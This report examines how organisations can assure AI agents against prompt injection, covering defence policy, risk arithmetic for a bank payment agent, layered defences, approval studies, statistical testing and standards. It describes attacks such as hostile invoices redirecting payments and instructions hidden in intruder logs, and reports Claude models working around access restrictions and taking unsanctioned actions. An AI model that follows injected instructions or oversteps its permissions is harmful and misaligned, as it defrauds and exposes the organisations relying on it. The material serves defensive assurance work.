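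The agencies also doubt current tests, because results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They think this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". That seems right about proving an agent safe but too pessimistic about finding out that one is unsafe, because a successful attack reveals a real weakness even if the test is imperfect. Officials can therefore rely much more on a test that finds a weakness than on one that doesn't.

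Until methods improve, the agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They say system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs. In one hypothetical case, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on agents in cyber defence, including live monitoring and a way to halt them.

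### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, usually called JSP 936, applies to all its projects that include AI. It ties approval to the residual level of what it calls ethical risk, a broad category that includes physical harm and security:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
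| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the ministry's investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other large organisation running the project |

The ministry defines residual risk as what remains when controls are "in place and working as intended". This definition suits a lock or a backup generator, but a prompt injection filter that is working as intended still lets some attacks through. A team that assumes the filter stops every attack could therefore rate the risk too low. Basing the rating on the measured share of attacks that get through would avoid that mistake.

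Several other requirements suit agents well. Teams must analyse how an adversary could mislead the AI with false inputs, and report all known remaining vulnerabilities to the person who owns the risk. A team would struggle to justify leaving a published attack success rate out of that report. Teams must also show that the system meets its performance targets with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. When they update the AI, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new. A supplier that builds on somebody else's model has to give "compelling arguments" that this doesn't undermine confidence in the result.

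JSP 936 also allows AI to be compared with people doing the same task. If AI takes over route planning, the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the routes. This standard is fair for ordinary mistakes but harder to apply to hijacking. A human planner probably wouldn't follow an instruction hidden in a delivery record, but an enemy might deceive or bribe one, and armies have little data for comparing these risks.

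The ministry's policy says that in some applications, unpredictable behaviour and untraceable requirements will make the risk too great, and AI "must not be adopted" there. Neither of the two US provisions includes such a statement. The policy is softer in practice, because its cover note describes it as an "aiming point" and lets teams that can't yet comply plan a route to compliance. Each of the ministry's major organisations now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal.

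### The dispute over speed

Officials who want agents quickly have a strong case against the present process. Carroll describes federal security compliance as a major barrier to getting the best American technology to the people who fight. An older system that stays in service during a three-year review may be riskier than the new one. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said decades of delayed maintenance had left its networks in potential peril, and called the ways an adversary could use cyber agents "mind-boggling" in their complexity (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). Defenders who wait for a person to approve each step may lose to attackers whose agents work in seconds.

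The Army is already planning on this basis. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. Another Army effort, Project Griffin, is meant to produce agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. Congress is also sympathetic to speed, since section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

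Project Griffin also illustrates the testers' worry, because its agents would read records of what intruders do, and intruders control some of that text. An intruder might hide an instruction there that gets an agent to ignore the attack or block a friendly server. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) said, "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

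The Department of Defense has had a manual for operational testing of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), since December 2024. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that wrote it to about 46 people, roughly half its previous size. Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) objects that the directive doesn't define which model updates are substantial enough to require new validation. That gap would matter just as much for an agent whose developer replaces its model twice a year.

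Some of the disagreement comes from assuming that a slow process is a rigorous one. A three-year review that never tries a prompt injection provides less evidence about hijacking than two weeks of attacks by a skilled team. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that unclear requirements are one reason military AI is delayed, and that clear ones would speed it up. If the contractor knew from the start which attacks the agent had to withstand, testing could begin during development.

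Officials' usual compromise of approving an agent quickly and monitoring it continuously works less well in defence than elsewhere. Fraudsters attack banks every week, so a bank's monitoring improves with practice. A state that has found a way to hijack the logistics agent has good reason not to use it until a war starts, so two years of monitoring without an incident would reveal very little. Only a red team acting as the enemy can find that attack earlier. The official could run the agent on the live network for a few months alongside the human planners, without letting it move anything, while the red team plants instructions in real supply records.

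## How limits on permissions change the answer

A 30% attack success rate (ASR) doesn't tell the bank how often an attack ends in a stolen payment. That also depends on what the agent is allowed to do and on the checks between its decision and the money leaving. For one hostile invoice:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \text{ASR} \times P(\text{later checks miss it, given that the agent is hijacked})$$

Suppose an employee reviews every payment before it is sent and catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. If 30% of hostile invoices hijack the agent, 3% would then lead to a theft (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03). In the earlier example of five hostile invoices a month, that is about two thefts a year instead of 18. A model ten times harder to hijack would achieve the same 3% without an approver, but the bank has more control over its own approval step than over how the developer's next model will behave.

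### When one deception fools both layers

The multiplication is valid only if the 10% is the employee's miss rate for payments that a hijacked agent proposes. A miss rate based on clerks' ordinary mistakes could be much too low, because the attacker's invoice may give a plausible reason for a new account number, and the agent may repeat that reason in the approval request the employee reads.

Suppose that in a share *s* of hijackings the same story also convinces the employee, who still catches 90% of the rest:

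$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.30 \times [\,s + 0.10\,(1 - s)\,]$$

| Hijackings in which the story also convinces the employee | Hijackings the employee misses | Hostile invoices that lead to a theft |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 19% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 16.5% |
| all | 100% | 30% |

The risk nearly doubles if just one deception in ten is shared. The best remedy is to show the employee evidence the attacker couldn't have written, such as the account number already on file.

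Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, extends the retry formula to layered defences. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through all of them is:

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

If each layer of defence misses 10% of attacks, an attacker who makes 60 attempts is almost certain to get past one layer, but has a 45% chance of getting past two and a 6% chance of getting past three. This drop is the best argument for layering, but the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently and that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts.

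Lohn also models an attacker who learns, so once he gets past a layer, it stays broken. Two layers that each fail 2% of the time then hold for only about 98 failed attempts on average. Without learning, he would need about 2,500 attempts.

To stop an attacker who learns from failed attempts, the bank has to notice those attempts. The payment agent's two layers, which fail 30% and 10% of the time, would block him about 11 times on average before he got through. If each failure has a 5% chance of exposing him, and the bank then shuts him out, he still succeeds about 62% of the time. At a 20% chance, this falls to about 24%. Lohn's detection formula would give lower figures because it uses the average number of attempts, which doesn't account for attackers who get lucky early. Many agents keep no record of the malicious instructions they ignore, so their operators lose this chance to detect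 an attacker.

### Narrow permissions and separate identities

Removing a permission is more reliable than adding a check, because it prevents one kind of harm however persuasive the attacker is. If the payment agent can't edit supplier records, an attacker can't use an invoice to make it change an account number. The agent would also look less risky under the OCC's tiers.

Permissions can be narrow in time as well. Instead of a standing right to make payments, the bank could give the agent permission to pay one supplier, up to a set amount, for ten minutes. If someone hijacked the agent while it was summarising email, it would then have no payment permission to misuse. This only helps if something other than the agent decides when to grant the permission. If software grants every request automatically, a hijacked agent can get the permission by requesting it.

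Each agent also needs its own identity. An agent that logs in as a clerk can do everything the clerk can, including tasks that have nothing to do with invoices, and the bank can't cut it off without locking the clerk out. With a separate account for each agent, the bank can limit what that agent can do, see what it did and revoke its access within seconds. A separate identity limits how far the damage from a hijacking spreads and how long it lasts, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking, since the hijacked agent still has valid credentials.

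### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A bank can also split the agent in two. One part receives only the employee's request and sets the steps in advance: read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, compare the account with the supplier record, and pay if they match. The other part reads the invoice and returns only the amount and account number. Text in the invoice could still produce a wrong amount, but it can't add a step such as emailing the supplier list.

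CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind, runs the plan in a restricted program that tracks where each value came from. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used.

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks and used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended agent. In the attacked runs it never called a tool that could change anything, so a payment agent behaving the same way would have made no payments. Differences in the model and the implementation probably explain much of the gap between 77% and 30%. A bank would have to measure task completion and token use on its own tasks.

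This design also does not suit some tasks. If an employee asks the agent to "deal with whatever the auditor needs", the agent cannot plan the task before reading the auditor's email.

### What stacked defences cost

The DefenseComposer study, from November 2026, is the best evidence on what happens when developers combine defences. Chen, Li and colleagues used 13 defences that filter or mark incoming text, restrict tools, check proposed actions or clean up what tools return. They tested 66 set-ups with Gemini 2.5 Flash: one undefended, 13 with a single defence and 52 with two to four. Each set-up went through 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked ones.

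In 21 of the 66 set-ups, at most 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Those 21 completed from 5% to 77.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80% for the undefended agent, and 12 completed fewer than half. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with attacks written for each combination.

| Set-up | Standard attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
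| No defence | 13.3% | 80.0% | 14% to 44%, depending on the attacks |
| Marked outside text, restricted tools | 0.4% | 77.5% | 8% |
| Action check, cleaned tool results | 0.0% | 50.0% | 11% |
| Four defences together | 0.0% | 5.0% | 8% |

The pair in the second row probably lowers the completion rate, although the table shows almost no drop. When Chen, Li and colleagues doubled the number of runs, the rate with the pair was 70%, about nine percentage points below the undefended agent's. On two other models, the pair lowered the rate by 15 points. Many banks would accept that drop for an agent that handles money.

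With all four defences, the agent did almost no useful work and resisted tailored attacks no better than with the pair. Standard attacks had a 0.0% success rate, largely because the agent was broken. Of its 38 failed tasks, 30 failed because the defences interfered with one another. In one case, a defence that marks outside text added its marker to a file's ID, so the file tool could no longer find the file. Fixing how the defences passed information along raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no standard attack succeeded.

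A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a very low attack success rate for an agent that completes few tasks. Buyers should ask for the completion rate from the same test and for results against attacks tailored to the whole combination.

### Fixed rules outside the model

Ordinary software can check each action against a rule that the model can't change. Progent, one such system, lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may call, and stops an attack from loosening them without being noticed. A useful rule for the payment agent would be to pay only the account on file.

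ConfGuard, also from November 2026, shows what such a rule can achieve and where it stops. It protects agents that schedule maintenance for industrial machines:

1. A statistical model uses sensor data to estimate a range for how many operating cycles the machine has left.
2. A fixed rule turns that range into a decision. If the whole range is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now. If the whole range is above 60, it needs nothing. Otherwise someone should inspect it.
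3. The agent reads the manuals and proposes a work order.
4. If the order's urgency differs from the rule's decision, the software rejects it. The agent gets one retry, and then a person decides.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested this with an open model, Qwen3-14B. When the model had only a defensive prompt, injected text produced the attacker's chosen urgency in 29% of attacked queries. With the rule, it never did. They note that the rule guarantees this result, because it rejects exactly what the test counts as a successful attack.

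The rule covers only urgency. Injections that changed a different field instead, such as the part number or the technician's certification, succeeded 18% of the time both without the rule and with the rule alone, and 16% of the time with all of ConfGuard's checks. A further check on where each value came from reduced this to zero.

A rule can make harmful decisions more common if an attacker controls the data it relies on. When the test attack altered the sensor readings, harmful decisions rose from 54% with the defensive prompt to 88% with the rule. The rule derived the wrong decision from the false readings, and the retry then pushed the agent to follow that decision. ConfGuard reduced the rate to 12% only with a second check, on whether the readings were physically plausible.

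The payment rule has the same strengths and weaknesses. As long as the supplier record is correct, no invoice can send money to a new account. The rule doesn't stop inflated amounts, duplicate invoices or charges for goods that never arrived. If a fraudster gets the record changed, every later payment to that supplier will go to the fraudster. The bank should keep the record in a system the agent can't write to, and ask any vendor that promises zero successful attacks which actions the promise covers.

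Strict rules also create work for people. ConfGuard passed 8% of ordinary decisions to a person, and would have passed 46% without the retry. An attacker who can't change a decision may still be able to flood the staff with cases to review.

### What a human approver can catch

The 90% catch rate in the payment example is optimistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four screens. In one scenario, the user had said an outside auditor should receive only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file, but the request did not show that the file contained the raw invoices.

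| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

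The information on the screen clearly affected how many unsafe requests reviewers missed, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. If the payment agent's approver missed unsafe requests at these rates, approval would cut a 30% model rate to 16.5% with the worst screen and 7.3% with the best, not to 3%.

The volunteers were unpaid and reviewed unfamiliar work, so experienced payment clerks may do better. But half of the requests in the test were unsafe, which made it easier than real work in one important way. If five of a bank's 10,000 monthly invoices are hostile and 30% of those hijack the agent, an approver will see about one bad request in 6,700 and will have little reason to expect the next one.

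At 33 seconds each, 10,000 approvals a month take about 92 hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

People also seem to get more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of code written by AI agents approved 27.9% of submissions in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their requests for changes fell by half. Averaged per reviewer, approvals rose by only about six percentage points. Better code could explain some of the increase, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

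Sending people only the cases that need them can reduce the load. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some dangerous actions, automatically approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. If the bank automatically approved payments to accounts already on file and sent an employee only the 100 or so new accounts each month, the reviews would take under an hour. Even at ten minutes per account, they would take about two working days.

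The bank should write those rules itself instead of leaving them to each user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the seven, while those who first wrote their own standing rules let through about 60%. The rule writers had mostly chosen "ask me" over "never", and then said yes when the agent asked.

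### Caps and reversal

A transaction cap limits how much each hijacking can cost, but doesn't make one less likely. With a cap of €5,000 per payment, a fraudster can still take €40,000 in eight payments, so the bank also needs daily limits for each supplier and for the agent as a whole. The size of legitimate invoices limits how low the bank can set the cap. If half of its invoices exceed €5,000, a human will again have to approve half of the payments.

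Delays give the bank time to undo a mistake. Lohn mentions slowing transfers and requiring approval for risky actions as advantages defenders have over faster attackers. If nobody looks into a held payment, the hold only delays the theft, so a bank that holds first payments to new accounts for a day should also notify the supplier through the contact details it already had.

People who approve an agent's actions should know which ones they can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show this, so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky. Disclosure of data can't be undone, so an agent that handles secrets or patient records needs tighter limits on what it can read.

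### When no attacker is involved

Agents sometimes exceed their authority without any injection. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), published two weeks later, discussed a cybersecurity test, run with safeguards off, in which another Claude model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

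These rates don't carry over to a payment agent, but an attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of failure at all. The failure could matter even if it is very rare, because it can happen on any task, not just hostile ones. If the payment agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and exceeds its authority on one in 10,000, it takes one unauthorised action a month on average, compared with 1.5 hijackings from five hostile invoices at a 30% attack success rate.

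Injection filters would not stop such an action, because it involves no injection. Narrow permissions, caps and fixed rules apply whatever the cause, which is a good reason to fund them first.

### Whether limits are enough

There is a strong case that a bank can tolerate a model that is often hijacked if the agent's permissions are well limited. If the payment agent can pay only accounts on file, up to a cap, most hijackings will achieve nothing. Automatic checks can also be more reliable than people. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. For one agent, it reduced unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%, with slightly worse performance on ordinary tasks.

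The opposing view is that limits this tight only suit agents that do very little. An agent that resolves supplier disputes needs permission to read emails and contracts, correct records, negotiate and sometimes pay, and an attacker could misuse any of these permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. In the DefenseComposer tests, most of the set-ups that nearly eliminated successful attacks also prevented the agents from doing most of their work.

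Each view is right about different agents. Limits work well when someone can say in advance what a correct action looks like and a program can check it, as with paying a known supplier or renewing a prescription that a clinician recently signed. Settling a dispute or planning a supply route under fire doesn't meet those conditions, so a bank or an army would have to rely mostly on the model's own resistance and on human reviewers. The evidence doesn't support trusting either with an irreversible action, but an agent doing this work can still be useful if it only writes drafts.

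The model's hijacking rate still matters when the limits are good. If the checks miss 10% of hijackings, replacing a model with a 30% hijacking rate with one with a 2% rate lowers the share of hostile invoices that lead to a theft from 3% to 0.2%. The approver also has fewer false requests to catch, and there are fewer attacks on whatever the rules don't cover.

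## What assurance standards ask for and what they might demand of agents

A bank that has limited its payment agent's permissions still has to convince its board, auditors and examiner that the limits work. Assurance is evidence of this that outsiders can check and that is kept up to date. People use the word loosely for test results, certificates and assurance cases, which establish different things.

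A test shows how one version of an agent responded to particular attacks. If an outside team sends a bank's agent 300 hostile invoices and none causes a loss, the bank has some evidence about how that version handles similar invoices, but it still doesn't know whether staff could shut the agent off in time.

Certification means that an outside body has checked a product or an organisation against published criteria, so what a certificate shows depends on those criteria. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a certification scheme for agents, but its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, warns against relying on certificates alone. It argues that a supplier's certificates and system cards don't show that a bank has configured and controlled the agent properly in its own environment.

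An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably secure for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. British regulators have long required similar "safety cases" for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Test results and certificates can serve as evidence. The argument shows what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove and which claims lack evidence.

### An assurance case for the payment agent

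Suppose the bank lets the agent pay only accounts on file and release at most €5,000 a day without an employee's approval. The top claim might be that prompt injection will cost the bank no more than €10,000 a year on average, and no more than €5,000 per hijacking. These figures are invented. The claim applies to one named configuration of model, tools and permissions.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
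|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay an account that isn't on file | Testers used the agent's own credentials to try, and the payment system refused | Someone gives the agent write access to supplier records |
| It can't release more than €5,000 a day | Testers tried to get round the cap by splitting payments | A second agent gets its own €5,000 |
| Staff stop a hijacked agent within a day | Timed drills with planted payments | The drills all took place on quiet weekdays |
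| At most one hostile invoice in 30 causes a loss | An independent team attacked 90 different scenarios and caused no loss | Fraudsters find a method the team didn't try |
| At most 60 hostile invoices arrive each year | Searches of past invoices for hidden instructions | Fraudsters learn that the agent pays out |

If all five claims are true, the expected loss is at most 60 × 1/30 × €5,000, or €10,000 a year. But if staff need three days to notice a hijacking, one attack could cost €15,000, and the top claim fails even though the agent is no easier to hijack.

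The last claim is the weakest, because past invoices are a poor basis for predicting how many attacks will come. A reviewer can see this at once and ask what happens at 600 hostile invoices, whereas a certificate or a single attack success rate would not have shown the weakness.

AIUC gives a shorter example of the same reasoning for an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The evidence starts with the risk and a control objective, followed by the tool settings, transaction limits and call records that implement the objective, and then an independent test that attempts unauthorised actions. The final record covers the acceptance criteria, findings, retest and residual risk. AIUC stresses that the institution, not the assessor, decides whether the result is within its risk appetite.

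Assurance cases can also go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A project team that wants to launch a payment agent has the same temptation to collect only favourable evidence, so someone outside the team should be assigned to try to disprove each claim.

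### How much testing a low rate needs

The 90 scenarios in the table come from a simple calculation. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* trials are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

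If there are no successes in 300 trials, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, it would need 3,000 trials without a success to say the rate is below 0.1%, and 90 would only let it say the rate is below 3.3%, or one in 30.

Any success raises the number of trials needed:

| Successful attacks | Trials needed to support "below 1%" | Trials needed to support "below 0.1%" |
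|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

A rule that demanded 300 clean trials would reject many agents that meet the 1% limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Larger tests that tolerate a few failures are fairer, but testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because a vendor who can keep adding trials until the result looks good will sometimes pass by luck.

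By the same rule, the 720 failed attempts against Anthropic's coding agent would support an attack success rate below about 0.4% if they were independent trials of a single model. But they covered three models. If the attempts were split equally, each model would have 240 trials and an upper bound of 1.25%.

Testing the layers separately can take far fewer trials. Showing that the payment agent meets its target of at most one theft in ten years, a rate below about 0.17%, takes 1,800 clean trials of the whole system. If the bank relies on a phone call to the supplier, it could instead show that at most 3.3% of hostile invoices hijack the agent (90 clean trials) and that the call misses at most 5% of the resulting payments (60 clean trials). That takes 150 trials, or about 180 for 95% confidence that both figures hold. The smaller number is enough only if the employees in the second test handle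 requests that a hijacked agent wrote.

### Repeated attempts and untested attacks

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. If every attempt in CAISI's repeated tests had carried the average 57% chance of success, independent of the others, nearly all the attacks would have worked at least once in 25 tries. Only 80% did, so some attacks were much harder than others, and repeating them mostly confirmed which ones.

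Anthropic's desktop tests of Claude Opus 5 show how badly the 3/*n* rule can mislead. Every success came from one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. Without that scenario, the tests would have recorded no successes in 2,600 attempts across 13 scenarios, and the rule would have given an upper bound of 0.12% on the success rate. Thirteen scenarios without a success can't rule out that as many as a fifth of similar scenarios have a weakness like this.

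Survey statisticians have a standard correction for the problem. With *m* attempts per scenario, *n* attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where *ρ* measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The Opus 5 desktop results imply a *ρ* of roughly 0.07, although a figure that depends on one weak scenario is very uncertain. With that value, 3,000 clean attempts support these bounds:

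| Scenarios | Attempts at each | Worth about | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 trials | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,840 trials | 0.16% |
| 30 | 100 | 380 trials | 0.8% |
| 10 | 300 | 140 trials | 2.2% |

Repeats still matter, because real attackers retry. But a buyer who reads "no successes in 3,000 attempts" should ask how many scenarios there were.

The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, a limitation that more trials can't fix. Suppose a bank's agent passes all 3,000 trials, but a tenth of the attacks it later receives use a method the testers never tried, and that method works 81% of the time, as CAISI's strongest new attack did. The real success rate would then be about 8%, even though the trials gave an upper bound of 0.1%.

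An agent can also pass because the test is broken. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, including fixing bugs in its standard attack scenarios. It's good practice to run the same attacks against a weak agent first. If none of them succeeds, the test is probably broken.

### What existing standards require

No major standard yet sets a maximum attack success rate for agents. Most require a process, such as risk assessment, or a control, such as logging, and let the organisation decide what result is good enough.

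ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known process standard and covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and a way of correcting problems. The organisation also chooses from a list of controls and explains its choices. Outside bodies certify organisations against the standard, but the auditors don't have to test the AI systems by attacking them. A bank could hold a valid certificate while running a payment agent against which 30% of attacks succeed, provided that it had assessed the risk and somebody had accepted it.

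NIST has several relevant projects, but none is finished for agents. The closest to a requirement is a set of control overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. An overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue lets each organisation choose how often to run penetration tests, and an overlay for agents could require them every three months and after each change of model. Such an overlay would affect military systems quickly, because teams seeking an authorisation to operate select their controls from this catalogue.

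NIST (2025) announced its control overlay project with a concept paper that August. According to NIST's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took its present name, COSIS, on 20 October 2026. By then NIST had published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as credit scoring. The page still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases.

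NIST presented a draft testing method in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a four-stage way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using a standard test. This would help a bank design a good test for its payment agent, but two banks could follow it and still get results that can't be compared.

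In another draft, NIST sets out preliminary good practice for automated benchmarks, including those for agents. This guidance should make published rates easier to interpret, though automated benchmarks can't replace skilled people adapting their attacks to one bank.

NIST is also writing a profile, or sector-specific version, of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) published the concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, in April. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors and describes the contents as risk management practices for operators to consider. The profile will therefore set out a voluntary process.

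### ETSI's baseline

Europe already has a finished security standard for AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, comes from the European telecommunications standards body and mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters for agents:

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
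|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Permissions | Grant only what the system needs, and assess the risk | |
| Updates | Tell users before changing a model | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Records | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for breaches and odd behaviour |
| Incidents | Write, test and maintain response and recovery plans | Make sure staff can restore a known good state |

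The ETSI standard is mainly a list of controls. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers and new tests after a major update, the two measures that would do most for the payment agent. It requires systems to "withstand" adversarial attacks but does not specify how many attacks or how skilled. Operators apply the controls according to their own risk tolerance, and ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

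If a developer knows of a threat that it can't resolve, the standard requires it to tell the organisations that operate the system, and they must tell their users. Prompt injection is plainly such a threat. A bank could use this clause to ask its supplier for the current attack success rate, although the standard doesn't require the supplier to have measured one.

Common methods for checking compliance have lagged behind. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a January 2026 summary by the industry group techUK, described the companion document on conformity assessment as still in development.

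### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is legally binding, but its security article sets no numerical security requirement. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but not an attack success rate.

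For a medication-order agent, this could mean publishing how often its orders are correct when nobody attacks it, but not how often a forged referral letter manipulates it. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance measures, so a security metric could still follow. Prompt injection isn't named in the article's list of attacks, but it arguably falls under inputs designed to make a model err.

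Lawmakers have postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

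The article also has a narrow scope. Of the payment, medication and logistics agents, only the medication agent is a likely candidate for coverage. An agent that only pays a bank's suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, and the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private standard written for agents, comes closest to requiring a measured result. Its release of 15 July 2026 calls for adversarial testing, including prompt injection, at least every quarter. Outside experts must also test every three months whether the agent's tool calls exceed its authority. The main controls include rate limits, transaction caps and logs. Human approval for sensitive actions and tamper-evident logs are optional.

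The tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with the certificate. But the requirements set no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attack attempts. Two certified agents could differ greatly in how hard they are to hijack, so a buyer should ask for the test report as well as the certificate.

AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in performance on evaluations as an example of a change that needs approval, but that figure could be read as percentage points or as a relative change. Opus 5's rise from 2.0% to 4.8% on Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark is only 2.8 percentage points, but a relative increase of 140%. A bank and its supplier could disagree in good faith about whether such a change needs approval.

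The certifier's independence is another concern. Accredited auditors such as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* service check the customer's policies and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps the customer close gaps beforehand. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Mindgard, raises the criticism that the certifier also has ties to the insurance. Those ties could benefit the buyer, since an insurer that pays claims loses money if its tests are too lenient. Still, a company that prepares, tests and certifies the same customer has an obvious interest in the customer passing.

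| Standard or project | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process | In use, with certification |
| NIST overlays (COSIS) | Controls | Agent overlays in development when last updated in October |
| NIST testing framework | A process | Draft, comments closed in October |
| NIST infrastructure profile | A process | In development in April |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Mostly controls, including a test | Published |
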